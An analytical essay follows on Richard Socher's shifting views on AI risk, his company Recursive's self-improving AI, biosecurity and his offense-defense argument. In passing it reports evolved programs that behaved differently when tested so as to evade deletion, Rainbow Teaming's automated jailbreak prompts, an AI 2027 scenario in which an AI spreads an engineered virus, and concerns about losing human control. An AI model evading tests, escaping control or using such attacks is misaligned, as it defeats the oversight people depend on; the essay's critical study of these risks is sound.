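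Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. So regulators were using the part of the law that Socher blamed on science fiction to ask about real events, while companies waited for most of the rules on particular uses.

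### Dangerous proteins

Socher did support some preventive rules. When Labenz brought up AI that designs proteins from a written description, Socher called this "a great example for where regulation makes sense". He first described a beneficial use of proteins, in an experiment he had read about. Researchers attached iron to one end of tiny carbon tubes and a protein that binds to brain cancer cells to the other. They injected the tubes into a mouse with a brain tumour and spun them with a magnetic field, which destroyed the cancer cells. He accepted that people could also use proteins to build "very bad viruses", and said governments could outlaw that.

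He then claimed, incorrectly, that the US had outlawed gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it, "just a couple of months ago". The federal government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. In May 2025, more than a year after the interview, an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but did not outlaw it.

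Socher doubted that an open protein model would be "the main deciding factor" in creating a new virus, because he thought the limiting factor was the laboratory. Anyone with a laboratory good enough to make and test the model's designs could instead use directed evolution, the method for which Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers using this method make random changes to a protein, test the results, keep the best and repeat.

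Later evidence partly supports him. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the genomes worked, but finding out which ones took a skilled laboratory. For people without that skill, general chatbots may matter more than protein models, because they can offer practical advice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of difficult laboratory questions, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, against 22% for expert virologists answering in their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than doing the work, and in a randomised trial reported in early 2026, novices with mid-2025 language models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Models have improved considerably since then.

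A tool that saves a competent group months of work, or lets more groups become competent, raises the risk even if the laboratory matters more, so "main deciding factor" is too demanding a test. A ban on dangerous research restrains scientists who obey the law, but Labenz was worried about people who want to kill everyone.

### Jobs

Socher expected AI to disrupt work on a very large scale, though not overnight. He told Labenz that some companies had still not moved to the cloud and that parts of Germany and the United States lacked full internet coverage. He expected AI to eventually bring much higher productivity, more wealth and new jobs to replace the old ones.

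He made the same argument on the podcast Keen On America, where he said that new jobs would emerge at "higher levels of abstraction". The episode notes say the conversation took place at the DLD conference in Munich but don't give the year. It was almost certainly 2025. DLD's *Answers, Agents, AGI* records that he spoke there that year, and the notes describe You.com as a service for knowledge workers and companies, which fits 2025 much better than his visit in 2023. He also predicted major breakthroughs in fusion energy and biology within 20 years. In response to complaints that AI companies profit from public knowledge, he said that widespread technology usually gives ordinary people access to what only the wealthy once had.

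Earlier machines created new kinds of work largely because people could move to tasks the machines could not do. Socher himself thought it reasonable to expect AI to automate most of the work in jobs done entirely on a computer, which include many jobs at a higher level of abstraction.

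## Whether his position changed when he began building self-improving AI

Early in 2024, Socher's main argument against fears of an AI catastrophe was that nobody worked on AI that sets its own goals, because there was no money in it. The following year he co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to reach superintelligence by having AI do the research that produces better AI. He still considers a catastrophe very unlikely, but his main argument is now that superintelligence will help people defend themselves more than it helps attackers.

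### Recursive

Recursive launched publicly in May 2026 after raising more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion from investors including GV (formerly Google Ventures), Greycroft, Nvidia and AMD. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M* gives 2025 as the founding year and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the founders' former employers. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

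Recursive's method relies on open-ended algorithms, which keep a growing archive of discoveries that differ in interesting ways and build new ones on the old. Ordinary training instead pushes a system towards the best score on a fixed measure. Recursive compares its method to biological and cultural evolution, and plans to apply it first to AI research and then to every other science.

In July the company committed $410 million, about two-thirds of what it had raised, to computing from Amazon Web Services. According to Dina's *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (2026), the company called this the smallest such deal it would sign. In Amazon's announcement, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher said that Recursive's system could already outperform years of human work, and that "as our research loops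 run autonomously, that advantage will compound".

On 21 October Recursive released its first model, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes an idea, builds it, tests it and uses the result to choose what to try next. It helped with nearly every part of Flint, including the data, training recipes and model design, according to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. A small team of people and AI agents finished the work in under four months. The process is recursive only if the Eureka Machine keeps producing better versions of itself, and Flint is not a version of the Eureka Machine.

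Recursive promised on its home page in May to "prioritize safety" but did not explain how. Jeff Clune, one of Socher's co-founders, has written more about the dangers and is far more worried than Socher. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the question and takes the risks "extremely seriously". In a 2024 *Science* paper, he, Bengio and others warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He works on self-improving AI anyway because he thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases, will probably outweigh the risks. He also believes that somebody will build it whatever he does, and that open-ended methods can help make AI safer.

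The argument from inevitability is the weakest of these. If others are going to build self-improving AI anyway, a careful company helps only if it displaces a careless one or teaches the others something. It might just add a competitor to the kind of race Bostrom warned about when he and Socher met.

Clune has better evidence that open-ended methods can improve safety. He cites Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method in which an AI writes prompts meant to get past another model's safeguards, keeps an archive of varied successes and builds on them to find more. These prompts worked more than 90% of the time on the models the researchers tested, and training on them made models safer. This is a small working example of the defence Socher has in mind, though finding hundreds of weaknesses doesn't show how many are left.

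### Does self-improving AI set its own goals?

Founding Recursive did not by itself contradict what Socher had said. He had denied that anyone was working on AI that chooses its own goals, and an AI can improve itself to pursue a goal that people gave it. Recursive's founders chose the goal of better AI, and the Eureka Machine chooses experiments to advance that goal.

The line is harder to draw with open-ended systems, because a system that picks its own next problem is choosing intermediate goals. Clune acknowledges that these algorithms carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise people. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), which he co-wrote, describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that had sped up.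 The programs evolved to evade the tests, though nobody had given them that goal. They stopped copying when they received the test inputs and kept copying quickly everywhere else.

Socher has also changed his definition of superintelligence, which in 2024 required it to set its own goals. In a 2026 interview with the website Thought Economics, he said there might not be a single threshold for it. He described intelligence as a volume in a space with many dimensions, such as language, vision, movement, social coordination and the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. In his view, none of these is necessary or sufficient, so something without a body can still be intelligent. He did not mention setting one's own goals.

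In the same interview he said that self-improvement was the next and maybe the last step needed to reach superintelligence. By his 2024 definition, Recursive would therefore be trying to build what he had said nobody was working on. That may not be so if he meant the looser definition, but then his earlier assurance doesn't apply to the systems Recursive wants to build.

His economic argument is also weaker now. Bostrom told him in 2023 that many investors would gladly make machines superintelligent if they could, and Socher has since found investors who want to do this.

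### Motives, paperclips and the perfect virus

When Thought Economics asked Socher about an essay he had written on AI safety, he said that people who fear doom assume a superintelligence would immediately want to kill everyone and would have a magical ability to do so.

Socher said it was "totally unclear why more intelligence leads to more wanting to kill everyone". That is true, but Bostrom's paperclip scenario never depended on the machine being hostile. Socher's objection to that scenario was no stronger than it had been in 2023. He again argued that such a clever machine would know when nobody wanted more paperclips, and now called the scenario a mixture of "superintelligence and super stupidity".

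He added that such an AI would know it needs humans to maintain its servers. That would give it a good reason to keep people alive, but only until machines can do the maintenance, and no reason to leave people in charge.

He then addressed what he considered the other side's best argument, an engineered virus, and allowed that people might direct the AI. This improved on his 2024 arguments about AI's goals, which had not covered a person who wants to kill everyone. He pointed out that a virus that kills instantly can hardly spread, and that the Spanish flu eventually became ordinary seasonal flu. The flu example is not very reassuring, since the virus killed tens of millions of people first, and smallpox stayed deadly for centuries.

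Socher said that a virus could kill everyone only if it spread harmlessly across the world and then switched on. In *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI does roughly this, using a chemical spray as the trigger. Socher argued that if anyone could program biology so perfectly, he would "just build a super vaccine against all such superviruses". He also said that the people trying to prevent such an attack would have far more resources than the "crazy people" trying to carry it out.

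But knowing how a virus works does not guarantee a vaccine. Forty years after scientists identified HIV, they still had none, although governments and charities had spent billions looking for one. On the other hand, an attacker would find it very hard to cause extinction, because the virus would have to reach and kill almost everybody, including people on remote islands.

### The defence argument in numbers

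Socher makes the full argument in *AI Safety Paradox*. The essay is undated, but it is later than the 2024 podcast, because it links to a post in which he discusses the falling price of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. He may have written it before he founded Recursive, so it would be unfair to assume that he invented the argument to justify the company.

He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of attack routes, N_d. Exploiting or closing one costs c, and c depends mainly on the price of intelligence, which is falling. Defenders with a budget of B_d can then close

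N = B_d / c

routes. Attackers traditionally have the advantage because they need to succeed only once. But as c falls towards zero, N reaches N_d, and no open routes are left.

The conclusion follows if the assumptions hold, but the protection may come very late. Suppose a system has 100,000 attack routes, and closing a route costs the same as attacking it. The defenders have $10 million and the attackers have $10,000. The attackers choose routes at random, without knowing which are closed.

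| Cost per route | Routes closed | Attacks tried | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99% |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% |
| $101 | 99,009 | 99 | 63% |
| $100 | 100,000 | 100 | 0% |

Falling costs at first make the system much more dangerous, even though the defenders have a thousand times as much money and every repair works immediately. Even with 99% of routes closed, an attack succeeds more often than not. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, reports a similar pattern in a simple model of attacks on software, where growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. Socher is describing the end of that process, but people would have to survive the earlier part to reach it.

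The number of attack routes can be finite but enormous. An attack may need to combine two or three weaknesses, and a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million sets of three. If attacks could involve any number of the 100 parts, there would be about 10^30 combinations, and testing them all at a billionth of a dollar each would cost roughly ten million times the world's annual economic output. Defenders would have to rule out whole classes of attack by reasoning, as good security engineers already do.

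Socher argues that the human body has a manageable limit too. Millions of viruses are possible in theory, he writes, but only about 40,000 are viable. His source is an analysis by one of You.com's AI agents, which is weak support for such an important number. A virus with a genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 possible single-letter changes and about 450 million possible pairs of changes. Many of these would disable the virus, and one vaccine can protect against many variants. Protecting a person against all 40,000 viruses would require such broad vaccines, because separate injections at one a day would take about 110 years.

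Finding a weakness is also much easier than repairing it in eight billion people. A company can sometimes patch its software within hours. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, but by the end of 2021 only about half the world's population had completed an initial course of any COVID-19 vaccine. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of that time, and cheaper intelligence would only partly shorten them. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow from 100 cases to a million in about 40 days.

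Socher had made a related point in 2024, when he said that the laboratory, not the AI, was the limiting factor in making a dangerous virus. If he was right, c does not fall to zero along with the price of intelligence. This would hold back attackers but also defenders, who have to produce and deliver billions of doses.

Socher lists conditions under which his argument fails, including if there are infinitely many attack routes or if attackers "could reduce their costs massively and defenders cannot". He thinks open-source AI makes a good outcome more likely, because both sides would then have similar abilities. Recursive has published Flint openly, which fits this view, but the company's larger ambition fits less well. Socher hopes Recursive's research advantage will compound, which could leave one group far ahead of everyone else. His argument would then depend on that group being a defender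 and on its AI following instructions.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Other writers also expect defenders to gain, especially in cybersecurity. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, suggests that AI agents could do the tedious work that security requires. Even a small charity could have virtual staff installing patches and watching for intruders around the clock. This addresses the gap between finding a flaw and fixing it, which Socher's formula leaves out. The essay concedes that attackers can still trick AI systems with malicious instructions, but suggests that people and AI may be harder to fool together than alone because they fail in different ways. It also suggests that defenders could protect many different systems partly by securing a common layer of AI. That would make updates easier, but a flaw in the layer would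 expose every system.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers the best support for Socher's case on biology. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that only one side in the scenario gets "AI superpowers", and asks what happens if both do. He agrees that people could not realistically deploy many of his countermeasures soon with today's technology, but argues that a world in which AI can kill everyone within a few years would also have much better defensive technology. This argument is more persuasive than Socher's super vaccine because it addresses the problem of deployment. Some defences, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps, can also work against a virus nobody has seen before.

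Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He sees an AI escaping control as only one way for this to go wrong, and argues that people who find that idea implausible have mistakenly dismissed existential risk altogether. This was a fair criticism of Socher in 2024. It is less fair to his newer argument, in which people may direct the attack, but Socher still has to show that defences will arrive before somebody uses that power.

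The interviewer from Thought Economics suggested to Socher that several superintelligences would bring the net risk of doom towards zero. Socher gave no figure in his reply, but said his reasoning made him "very optimistic". Whether several are safer than one depends on how independent they are. If three defending AIs each have a 10% chance of missing an attack and fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw disables all of them, that figure rises to about 5.1%. Shared flaws are quite likely because companies often train models on similar data with similar methods. More superintelligences also mean more potential attackers.

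Socher's defence also requires people to run AI that is extremely good at attacking, and to trust it with a list of their weaknesses. The Claude models broke in during security tests in 2026, so the testing he recommends can do damage.

### 2024 and 2026 compared

| | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom | "10 to the minus whatever, a tiny, tiny number" | No figure, but "very optimistic" |
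| Superintelligence | Conscious, sets its own goals, surpasses all humans | Many dimensions, no single line |
| Who is building it | Nobody, because there is no money in it | Recursive, among others |
| Main reassurance | Real AI has no reason to plan our destruction | Cheap intelligence lets defenders close every attack route |
| Engineered viruses | The laboratory is the limiting factor | The same AI could make a super vaccine |
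| Preparing for future threats | Mostly a waste, because people predict them badly | AI can find and close them in advance |

The last row shows the sharpest reversal. In 2024 he compared work on future dangers to planning how to smash a rogue computer's vacuum tubes. His argument about defence now depends on identifying future attacks thoroughly enough to stop all of them. The two views are compatible if AI will be much better than people at predicting threats, and he does say that such thorough protection used to be impossible for most complex systems. But somebody has to build and pay for that protection, which makes it harder to justify giving the subject only "a couple of researchers".

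His general optimism has changed much less. On 3 May 2026, Socher (2026) complained on X about "so much negative thinking and panic about AI", and predicted that everyone would be more productive "once it's settled". He was replying to a post about rising demand for software engineers, and was discussing work and access to services, not extinction. In September he published *The Eureka Machine*, a book on how AI could speed up scientific discovery, which a Kirkus review described as a view of AI's "positive potential".

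Explaining why he now works on self-improving AI, Socher told Thought Economics that his career had been a series of steps in removing manual work from AI research. Researchers stopped designing features by hand, then stopped designing a new architecture for every task, and now spend their time on prompts and on improving individual models. He believes AI can now take over much of this work too. In a post called *Constructive Optimism*, he recommended trying to build artificial superintelligence even if "we may not get to it very soon", because the attempt would bring progress anyway.

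That explains the company better than it explains the new safety argument. In the essay and the interview, he does not mention his earlier claim that nobody was working on the dangerous kind of AI, or say why he stopped relying on it. He may still believe it, given how narrowly he defined that kind of AI. But he has raised $650 million to build superintelligence, so he can no longer reassure people by saying that nobody is building it.
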